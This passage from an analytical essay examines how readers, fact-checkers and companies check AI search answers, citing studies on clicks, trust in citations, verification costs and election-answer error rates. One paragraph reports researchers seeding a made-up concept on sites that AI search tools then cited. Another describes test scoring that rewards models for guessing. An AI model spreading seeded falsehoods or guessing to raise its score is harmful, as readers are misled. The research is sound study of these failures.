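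Fact-checkers also can't keep up with the volume. The 39 organisations in *FACTors* checked 118,112 claims in thirty years. Xu and colleagues collected overviews for 40 days and broke them into 98,020 claims. Checking them all at $600 each would cost about $59 million. Most of those claims, such as the kick-off time of a football match, don't need three days of a journalist's work. But nobody knows in advance which ones do, and a fund can pay to check only a tiny share of the claims.

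Even prominent false claims often go unchecked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unproven rumours on Twitter around the US elections of November 2022. They searched Google for fact-checks and found them for 63 of the rumours (47%). Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about supposedly impossible results but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. The typical check came four days after the rumour first appeared, by which time users had published 79% of the posts spreading it. The researchers counted only outlets that an independent rating site considered unbiased and highly credible, so they may have missed some checks. But the United States has more fact-checkers than any other country, so coverage elsewhere is probably thinner.

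More money should improve these figures, since fact-checkers seldom repeat each other's work. In *FACTors*, only about 4% of the checks covered a claim that had already been checked, so extra staff would mostly check new claims. More money would do less to speed up checks, because a fact-checker may have to wait a day for an election office to call back, while a rumour can spread in an hour.

Answer engines could also help more people see fact-checks. Posts linking to fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about the rumours, and people shared them almost entirely within their own political camp. Someone who asks an answer engine whether a rumour is true could get the fact-check in the reply, whatever their politics. When thousands of people ask about a claim, a $600 fact-check and an answer engine that uses it work well together. The company that runs the engine has the stronger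 reason to pay, because it can't get the fact-check if the fact-checker has closed.

Common funding leaves out claims that matter to only a few people. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, the most common subjects were social issues, elections and public health. No fact-checker will spend three days finding out whether an unknown man applying for a flat has a fraud conviction, however large the fund.

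## Do readers check, and does checking help them?

When a claim is too minor for a fact-checker and the company hasn't examined it, only the reader can catch a mistake before somebody acts on it. The four views first disagree about whether readers will do this. People who want to leave checking to readers have to believe that readers check the answers that matter and that checking usually leads them to the right answer. People who would require the company to check tend to doubt both. Researchers have tested these beliefs by recording what people click, tracking their eye movements and deliberately giving them wrong answers.

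### Before AI answers

People who used source lists weren't careful judges either. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007, *In Google we trust*) tracked where college students looked as they searched Google. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the extracts there were less relevant than others on the page. When the researchers deliberately made the results worse, the students looked more carefully but still did less well.

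*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* reports an experiment that repeated the test with 25 people about a decade later. Position still influenced where people looked more than relevance did, but trust in the ranking had weakened.

The fair comparison for reading an AI answer is opening the first or second search result, since few people ever weighed ten sources against each other. Google's ranking largely determined which page a searcher opened, but she still read the sentence in its context, on a page that somebody had written, with the site's name at the top.

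### What an overview does to clicking

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center log their everyday browsing, which included 91,121 visits to Google result pages. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, users opened a source cited in an AI overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

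The 1% is probably somewhat too low. The Pew researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, the most that Google then showed on a desktop screen without another click, so the figure misses clicks on later links. The researchers also collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after the searches, and some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then.

The comparison between 8% and 15% has a different weakness, because Google shows overviews for particular kinds of search. Someone who types a question may want only a sentence, while someone who types a shop's name wants its website. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but other differences could still explain part of it. The researchers don't claim that overviews caused the gap.

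Agarwal and Sen dealt with this by deciding at random who saw overviews. In January 2026 they recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome extension. For 396 people, Google worked as usual for two weeks. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of the people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

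In the April draft, AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38% and increased the number of zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 33%. The 17 June revision puts these figures at 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*. The April draft gives more detail on where clicks were lost.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
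|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview: clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The same searches: share with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Overview at the top of the page: clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down: clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches that trigger no overview: clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Out of 100 searches that triggered an overview, 46 led to a click when the extension hid the overview and 28 when it didn't. So in about 18 searches out of 100, the overview kept people from opening a page they would otherwise have opened. As a check on the method, the last row covers searches with no overview to hide. The two groups behaved almost identically there, so the overviews must have caused the difference in the other searches.

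The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google places more than 80% of them. That fits the older finding that people rely on whatever comes first, but Google doesn't choose the position at random, so the questions may also differ between positions. The drop was larger among people over 37 and among those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools. How much people trusted AI information made no significant difference.

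Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, reports that once people had clicked through to a website, they behaved much the same there whether or not they had been seeing overviews. If overviews removed only idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer or more active than the average visit was before.

Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. The people without overviews opened more pages but didn't feel that searching had become harder. This suggests that the time an overview saves is often too small to notice, although a survey after two weeks is an imprecise way to measure savings of a minute or so. Agarwal and Sen didn't test whether either group ended up with the right answers.

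The extension sent a third group, of 295 people, to AI Mode for every search. They opened 0.36 pages per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a conversation and its follow-up questions as one search. But many people in this group dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, and those who stayed rated the search experience at only about 3 out of 5. The people who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen if everyone used it.

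The experiment covered paid study participants who use Chrome on desktop, and its sample was smaller than the roughly 1,500 people planned in the registered outline, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. Still, clicks fell by about 40%, which is close to the drop of almost half in Pew's more representative panel. Across all American Google searches, the share that ended without a click rose from 60% in 2024 to 68% in the first four months of 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026).

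### What clicks leave out

Most of the lost clicks were probably never meant as checks, because people opened the pages to get an answer. A click on a cited source may not be a check either, since the reader may want to know more or buy something.

A low click rate could be sensible. By the rule that a check should be worth the effort, readers should leave most answers unchecked, and 1% might be the right rate if about one answer in a hundred matters enough. To know whether readers choose well, we'd have to know which answers were wrong and how much harm a mistake would have done, and browsing records contain neither. The April draft by Agarwal and Sen also doesn't separate health questions from football scores, so it can't show whether people keep clicking when the stakes are higher.

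Readers can also check without clicking. He, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SearchLog*, built a tool for recording searches in the laboratory because logs of clicks and visited pages miss what people read on the results page. For example, a reader may notice that the overview gives 2024 and an extract below it gives 2023, but a click log would record only that she left the page.

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people in Melbourne looked while doing ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity each year. Each task used a copy of a Google page with an AI overview above the ordinary results. Participants paid significantly more attention to the overview than to the links, but they then looked at the links in much the same pattern as people in studies from before AI overviews.

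So readers do continue past the overview, at least in a laboratory with no time limit. Eye movements alone don't show whether they were comparing it with what followed. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, and the researchers left out health and politics. For technical reasons they also removed the reference links from the overviews, so the experiment can't show how people use those links.

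Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, came closer to measuring deliberate checks, because they told people to judge whether answers were accurate. Twelve undergraduates used nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers counted how often the students clicked a reference or hovered over it, which opens a preview in many systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

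The students were still satisfied, giving most systems more than 4 out of 5. These included Qwen, a Chinese system whose references the researchers had rated least accurate. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and some may have known the answers already (one question was why leaves change colour in the fall). But if people seldom open the references when asked to judge accuracy, they are unlikely to open them more often without being asked.

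### Links as reassurance

Links that readers don't open can still affect what they believe. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how references affect trust. They showed a nationally representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, using text from Google's AI Overviews. Some people saw the answers with references and some without, and some of the references were invented or led nowhere.

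References raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it with a friend by the same amount whether or not the references were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology.

References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation. On vaccines and climate change they made no significant difference, perhaps because many people had already made up their minds. The study measured trust by people's agreement with statements such as "I think this response is accurate", so nobody had to act on an answer.

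On average, people also trusted the same text less when Li and Aral presented it as AI-written rather than as ordinary search results. This was the only result whose statistical significance changed in a further test. If it holds, it is mildly encouraging, because it means readers don't believe an answer merely because an AI model wrote it. But the people who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time looking at them.

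Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were chosen at random and had nothing to do with the question. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

Ding and colleagues had expected this because they see trust as the opposite of monitoring, in the sense that we trust people when we don't feel the need to check up on them. But the experiment let people choose whether to check, so it can't separate two possible explanations. People who opened a random citation may have lost confidence because they saw it was irrelevant, in which case checking worked. Or they may have opened it because they were already suspicious, in which case checking didn't cause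 the distrust.

A reader who opens a cited link can find out whether the page supports the claim, but one who doesn't sees only that the claim has a source and takes the answer to be more reliable, whether or not it is. If only about one visit in a hundred leads to a click on a cited source, most readers are in the second group. This weakens the argument that companies have done their part by supplying links, because the links also reduce the suspicion that would lead readers to open them.

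### Some always check, others never do

Over-reliance, or accepting a wrong AI answer, was common in the SUV experiment, but participants had only the AI tool. Someone who believes readers have a duty to check could argue that real readers can also search the web.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which included working links, and a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. For every participant, three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong.

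Most participants opened pages other than AI services either for all six questions (82 people, or 41%) or for none (63, or 32%). Only the remaining 54 checked some answers and not others, as readers are supposed to do.

Almost all the variation in who checked came from differences between people rather than between questions. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. They opened more outside pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but no more when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

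Afterwards, most people described their checking differently. In written comments, 115 said they checked depending on the circumstances, often when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked by asking another AI system, which the count of 54 doesn't include. But they can't have been very good at recognizing wrong answers, or more of them would have visited other pages when an answer was wrong.

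The participants who did check hardly ever used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. Most of the rest came from their own searches. Searching independently is a reasonable way to check, since it can reveal a mistake that the cited page shares with the chatbot's answer. Because people check this way, clicks on cited sources, the figure that sounds most damning in the Pew data, miss a large part of their checking.

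People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than people who opened fewer. Those who consulted other AI services were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy, but the evidence for it is thin. People who tended to use other AI services did better overall, but when the same person used them more than usual on a particular question, she was no more likely than usual to get it right. On the questions where the chatbot was wrong, neither web pages nor other AI services made a significant difference.

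The choice of questions accounts for at least part of this. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and found that web pages disagree on most of these. One asked which animals other than primates were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, so many pages name elephants. Some sources, including Wikipedia, name magpies. Someone who had read "elephants" in the chatbot's answer could search, find a page that agreed and stop there. Another question was about the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009 and the wrong one was 2000, and the difference depended on legal wording.

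A departure time or the dose on a package leaflet is much easier to check, because a single page gives the answer. So the experiment shows that checks can fail when sources conflict, but not that they usually fail. The participants may also not be representative, since most people who started the survey left when they learned about the tracking software they would have to install.

### Doubting everything doesn't work either

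Becoming more suspicious of every answer may not help readers who can't tell which ones are wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Over all six questions, their doubts made them slightly less accurate.

That happened when half the answers were wrong. The answer engines people use every day are right much more often, so general suspicion would catch fewer errors and lead people to reject more correct answers. The finding concerns suspicion people already had, not suspicion prompted by a warning, but it is one more reason to doubt that a notice under every answer helps.

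People who were more familiar with AI terms didn't check more often, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong and did no worse when it was right. By contrast, people who felt familiar with the subject were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did, though only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned its tone afterwards.

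### When checking makes things worse

Checking can also mislead readers. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recent news stories, some of them false. In the first experiment, with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. Four more experiments had consistent results.

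If 30 people in 100 would have believed a false story without searching, a 19% increase means about 36 would believe it after looking it up. The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. This is plausible because reliable sites may not yet have covered a day-old story, and the sites that have may be repeating it.

Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but Aslett and colleagues found inconsistent evidence of an effect on belief in true stories from mainstream sources.

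These people were using a search engine and judging the results for themselves, so the experiments are as much a warning about source lists as about AI answers. Sending readers back to the links won't help if the links are bad. But recent false news is an unusually hard case. In the SUV experiment, people with links did well because the web pages had the correct figure.

Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with an AI system and could also look elsewhere. Web searches made them less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy. But people with the AI system checked less than people without it and gave fewer correct answers overall.

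In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered yes-or-no health questions using ten links, an AI overview or a chat assistant. People who saw an overview with a wrong answer were less often correct afterwards. Few participants in any group opened a page. The researchers think this was mainly because the extracts on the results page often seemed to settle a yes-or-no question. They didn't find all the differences they expected between the interfaces.

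Checking is worth less than the earlier rule implies, because the rule counts the errors a check finds but not the harm it can do. As an invented example, suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and checking corrects four in five of the wrong answers but leads the reader to reject one in twenty of the correct ones. If she checks 1,000 answers, she corrects 80 and wrongly rejects 45. Checking still helps, but the net gain is 35 answers, not 80. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, she corrects 40 and wrongly rejects about 47, so she would have done better to believe everything. Checks therefore become less useful as the answers improve, unless the reader checks against a source that seldom misleads her.

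### Ten pence a question

A defender of the reader's duty can object, as with the SUV experiment, that the participants had little to lose. Yazan and colleagues paid people £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy bonus of 10p a question. Even someone who knew that half the answers were wrong and was sure to find every error would have gained an average of only 5p per check, equal to about 14 seconds' pay. A person who accepted the chatbot's answer under those terms showed only that she wouldn't check it for so little money.

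By this calculation almost nobody should have checked, yet 82 people opened other pages for every question, evidently not for the money. They may have wanted to be right, or they may have done what they thought the researchers expected, since each page had a search button and they had been shown how to use it. The experiment may therefore have encouraged some people to check while giving others no reason to, so we can't tell whether people outside the laboratory would check more or less.

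None of these studies raised the stakes for the same people on the same question. The Pew panel and the extension experiment recorded real searches, where people had real reasons to care about the answer, but the researchers didn't know which answers were wrong. In the laboratory, researchers did know, but participants had almost nothing to lose from a mistake. The claim that readers check carefully when the answer matters to them remains largely untested. Court cases offer only mixed support. Frederick Riehl spent ninety minutes on one suspicious answer, but some lawyers still cite invented cases in filings despite the penalties.

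Higher stakes also wouldn't help a reader identify which answer is wrong. She could check every answer about medicines, but that is a lot of work for a patient with a dozen questions about a new prescription. And when an answer is about somebody else, as with the landlord and the applicant, the reader has as little at stake as in the laboratory.

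## Who can find errors most cheaply?

If an AI answer departs from the page it cites, a person or a computer program can find the error by comparing the two texts. Finding an error copied from the page should take much more work, because it requires a second source.

### What the cited page gives away

Xu and colleagues used an AI model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to measure how many such errors Google's overviews contain. Grok first split each overview into single claims, rewrote each claim so that it made sense by itself, for instance by replacing "he" with the person's name, and dropped repetitions. This produced 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews, or about 13 each. Grok then compared the claims with the full text of the cited pages and gave each claim one of five verdicts.

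| Verdict | Share of claims | Claims in a million such overviews |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it | 84.6% | 11.1 million |
| A cited page supports it, but only loosely | 4.4% | 570,000 |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | 180,000 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | 350,000 |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | 910,000 |

The last three rows make up the 11% of claims without support. Grok read every page, but a reader can find a contradiction by opening only the page that contains it. To establish that no page mentions a claim, she has to read all of them, and the median overview cites eight.

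Two graduate students, including the paper's first author, then repeated part of the work by hand. In 100 overviews, Grok had extracted only 24 of 1,379 claims badly but had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The students agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, and the other two were too lenient. None of the 60 unfavourable verdicts they examined was a false alarm. So a cheap model can do this comparison about as well as a graduate student.

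The 11% itself is less certain. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video may have counted as unsupported. If all such claims were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because an overview takes the temperature from a live feed and the cited page changes within hours, so a later comparison finds a mismatch. In the climate category, which consists largely of forecasts, only 48% of claims passed. A reader who opened the page the next morning would also wrongly conclude that the overview had made an error.

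Health answers did better than average, with support for 94.8% of claims, though the sample had only 74 health overviews.

Some AI answers cite no sources, so readers have nothing to check them against. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put routine mental-health questions, such as how doctors diagnose PTSD, to the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews. Of 1,140 answers, 83 had no citations. Missing citations were more common outside English. ChatGPT cited nothing in a third of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and in 23% of those in Japanese. Google's overviews cited nothing in 30% of their answers in Hindi. These percentages come from about 30 answers each, but they suggest that readers get the fewest links in languages where they have few alternatives.

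### Right answers without support

Missing support from linked sources is a poor guide to which AI answers are wrong. Oumi, a company that builds AI models for checking claims, tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the passages they linked to.

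A third of all the claims in these overviews lacked support. Nearly nine in ten of those unsupported claims were in overviews that had answered the question correctly. Someone who hunted for wrong answers by following unsupported claims would therefore mostly land on right ones. (Some of the unsupported claims may themselves be false, because Oumi tested only the answer to the question it had asked.)

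Oumi also compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while right answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. A program that flagged every unsupported claim would have flagged more right answers after the change, even though fewer answers were wrong.

Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. It objected that people don't normally search for SimpleQA questions and that some of the set's official answers are wrong. Oumi also has a product to sell. It compared each overview with only the linked passages, not the whole pages, which probably explains much of the gap between the 33% of claims it found unsupported and the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. The share of overviews with no unsupported claims was similar, at 42% in Xu and colleagues' larger sample and 43%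 among Oumi's correct overviews.

### When the page is wrong too

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Within a week, four of the tools were citing it. Most of the other topics the researchers planted failed, so this isn't easy to do at will. When it works, though, the cited page contains exactly what the answer attributes to it, so checking the answer against the page won't reveal the error. Looking for a second source may not help either, since nobody else has written about the concept to contradict it.

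Honest pages that have gone out of date are probably a more common problem. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six AI models with web search 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 6% of the answers were outdated and another 6% were wrong in some other way. An outdated answer might give the dates of the last election, and a government page that nobody has updated would support it. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. The models cited mostly government sources, but the researchers found no clear relationship between what a model cited and how accurate it was.

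A larger audit in October produced a similar figure. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers that seven services, including Google's AI Overviews, gave about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

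Error rates depend heavily on the questions and on what an auditor counts. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% and a major inaccuracy in 20%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The 45% doesn't contradict the 5.1%, because the journalists also counted faults such as missing attributions.

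AI tools do better with false claims that are already well known. NPR and NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR wrote in the headline of *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". In the election study by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model endorsed the false claims in leading questions more than 4% of the time. Reporters and fact-checkers had probably dealt with most of these claims already, so a search would turn up a page correcting them, whereas few people publish corrections of details like a county's old polling hours.

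A second source also has to be independent of the first. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers, cites a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if the page repeats what an AI model wrote elsewhere, reading both does not give a reader two independent sources.

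### Checking pages instead of answers

Someone could check the pages before any engine draws on them. This would work best where engines rely on few sites. In the mental-health audit, ten sites received 43.6% of the citations in English answers, so a panel of doctors who reviewed those sites' pages would cover a large part of what the engines cite. Nguyen and colleagues classified the sites by type but didn't test whether the pages were right or supported the answers. Based on their figures, the panel should probably start with pages cited on medication questions, where a third of the citations led to commercial health sites, a larger share than for any other subject.

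For trending topics, the same approach would take far more work. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 56% of the cited sites appeared only once in 40 days. Three of the four most cited sites were YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, where each page may come from a different person.

Readers who distrust the pages the overview cites probably won't find a much better source by opening an ordinary search result. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the first ordinary result averaged 0.78 and the cited pages averaged 0.74.

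### The price of a machine check

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what it costs to check AI-written text with AI. They prompted seven AI models to write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, such as measles outbreaks and housing finance. An AI agent, a program that decides what to search for and read next, then fact-checked the articles using the open web.

The average article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. Of the checking cost, 11.46 cents paid for four or five web searches at 2.5 cents each, and the other 6.40 cents paid for the agent's reading and reasoning. With the two cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. A million articles from Grok 4.1 Fast would cost $1,300 to write and $216,000 to check, 169 times as much.

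That ratio is high mainly because some models write for almost nothing. Checking an article cost 15 to 22 cents whichever model had written it, while the cost of writing varied more than thirtyfold. For an answer engine, it is more useful to compare the 18-cent cost of checking with what the answer earns or what an error would cost. The articles were also deliberate fakes full of invented experts, so they were probably harder to check than ordinary search answers.

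An answer engine can save most of the search cost because it has already found the pages from which it wrote the answer and can check the answer against them. Huang and colleagues didn't price this simpler check, but the 6.40 cents for reading and reasoning is a reasonable guide. It may be too high, because their agent also had to plan searches and read useless results. A cheaper model would reduce the cost further. Writing an article with Grok cost about a tenth as much as writing one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same line as the model that did the fact-checking. If the cost of reading falls in proportion, the check would cost about 0.6 cents.

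These figures can be set beside the costs of human checking used earlier.

| How someone checks the answer | Cost per answer | Cost for a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model compares it with the pages already found | 0.6 to 6.4 cents | $6,000 to $64,000 |
| An AI agent searches the open web | 18 cents | $180,000 |
| One reader spends two minutes on one claim | 60 cents | $600,000 |
| An employee spends half an hour | $30 | $30 million |
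| A fact-checker investigates one claim | $600 | $600 million |

The difference in cost is greater per error found. At the higher price of 6.4 cents an answer, the company would spend $64,000 to find about 350,000 claims that a cited page contradicts, or 18 cents each. A reader who picked claims at random would have to check about 38 to find one such contradiction, which would take $23 worth of her time. In practice, she checks the claims that matter to her, such as the dose of a medicine rather than the name of its manufacturer, so the errors she finds matter more. But the company would have to value each of those errors more than a hundred times as highly to make up for the difference in cost.

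Google handles five trillion searches a year and shows overviews on 14% of them, or 700 billion overviews. Comparing each one with its pages would cost about $4 billion a year at 0.6 cents per overview and $45 billion at 6.4 cents. Both totals would be lower if many people got the same stored text, because Google would have to check it only once. If an answer earns 2 cents in advertising, as in the earlier example, the cheaper comparison costs less than a third of that, and the open-web check costs nine times the 2 cents. A company could reasonably compare every answer with its sources and use the open-web check only for subjects such as medicine.

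A small answer engine pays more than Google for the same work, because the 2.5 cents per search is an outside supplier's price and Google can search its own index. An open-web check may cost a small company the full 18 cents and Google closer to 6.

### What happens after a flag

Finding a suspicious claim is cheap, but somebody then has to decide what to do about it. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the overviews they sampled. If a company had an employee spend half an hour on each overview with such a claim, a million overviews would cost about $17 million in human time, hundreds of times the cost of the machine comparison. Even if employees reviewed only the overviews that a page contradicts, there would still be many thousands.

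The company could instead delete flagged sentences automatically. This costs almost nothing, but it removes true statements along with false ones, and the remaining text may no longer make sense.

Open-web checks raise false alarms as well. Some of the articles in VEX-Bench were distorted versions of genuine news reports. The agent also checked the genuine reports and found support for about 96% of their claims. Some of the remaining 4% may have been real mistakes, but if they were all false alarms, and each claim in an accurate 13-claim answer had the same 4% chance of raising one, about 41% of such answers would contain at least one false alarm.

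The agent also couldn't settle claims that required an expert or unpublished records.

### Models that guess

The easiest errors to find are the ones the model itself marks as doubtful. Whether it marks them depends partly on how its developer trained and tested it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it should always guess. A developer who chooses models by their scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

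Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure, because at exactly 75% the expected gain of 0.75 points equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3 points. A larger penalty would require more certainty but would also produce more blank answers, and a reader who gets a blank answer has to go back to the source list.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking a model can save people by stating how sure it is. Four AI models did six kinds of paperwork from financial services, such as extracting the fees from a fund's documents. When a model only did the task, a reviewer couldn't tell which items were doubtful, so she had to review all of them. When the model also had to cite a passage for each item and state its confidence, she could start with the items it was least confident about and stop after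 reviewing 49% of all items. In 17 of 20 tests, the errors she missed made up no more than 1% of the items.

When the models also checked their own work, the reviewer's share fell slightly, to 44%. The self-checking version took 2.3 times as long as the plain one and met the 1% limit in 16 of 20 tests. Ahuja treats that as a failure of self-checking, but the difference between 16 and 17 could easily be chance. The lack of any detectable improvement in accuracy is more telling.

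These results come from a small study by one researcher, and fund documents differ from web searches. The task most like writing a search answer was summarising long public filings. On that task, given one correct and one incorrect claim, the model was more confident in the correct one only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If search answers are similar, asking the model how sure it is won't tell readers much.

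Some services make far more errors than others. In the October election audit, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Accuracy in that audit depended more on the service than on the question. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar spread in the share of English answers that were complete and accurate, from 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. They asked each question only once and had to test Meta's model by a different method, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

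These rates include both guesses and faithful copies of old pages. They still show that companies can prevent many errors, since some already make a third as many as others. A reader can benefit from the difference only if she knows which service is better, and she can't learn that from a service's own answers.

Caution leaves some readers without an answer more often than others. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

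### Is human checking the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the time people have to check it becomes the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience, so the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening. Companies still have a reason to use AI unchecked in that gap because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

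Another explanation from the model is that chatbots succeeded early because people can verify a chat reply, an image or a short piece of code in seconds. That may be true of an image, but most search answers usually take minutes to verify, and many readers skip the check. People look up a departure time because they don't know it, so they can't recognise a wrong one at sight. AI search spread mostly without verification, which fits the prediction of unchecked use better than the explanation of why chat came first.

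An AI model can compare an answer with its sources for cents, so human time isn't the limit. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both models may have the same blind spots. The evidence is mixed. Ahuja's models gained no accuracy from checking their own work, but when Xu and colleagues used one company's model to check another's, people agreed with 98% of the verdicts. The warning has more force when a model must judge whether a text is true, which is harder than comparing two texts. If the writing model and the checking model both rely on an outdated government page, they will make the same mistake even if they come from different companies.

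The argument is stronger for establishing facts, where fact-checkers already can't keep up. If all 437 fact-checking projects published 500 reports a year, they would cover about 220,000 claims, while a million overviews contain about 13 million claims.

Machines that sort answers for human reviewers help less than they seem to. In Ahuja's tests, citations and confidence figures halved the reviewer's work, but if the company then doubles the number of answers, the reviewer has as much to do as before.

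A person can fix more errors by correcting a source than by correcting an answer. Election officials and civic groups produced most of the pages that the models in the election study cited. A county clerk who spends an hour replacing the 2024 dates on her website can correct the answers that every service reading it gives to thousands of voters. However, she can't easily tell which of her pages the services use, and the companies that benefit don't pay for the hour.

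## Does the law treat an AI answer as the company's own statement?

A company can compare an AI answer with its sources for a few cents or less. It has more reason to do so if the law treats the answer as the company's own statement. If an AI overview is legally just a display of other people's pages, Google can wait for a complaint, as it can with links. If the overview is Google's own statement, Google is responsible for it much as a newspaper is for its articles. Two German regional courts, which hear cases at first instance, ruled differently on this question four days apart in 2026.

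### Two false stories in six days

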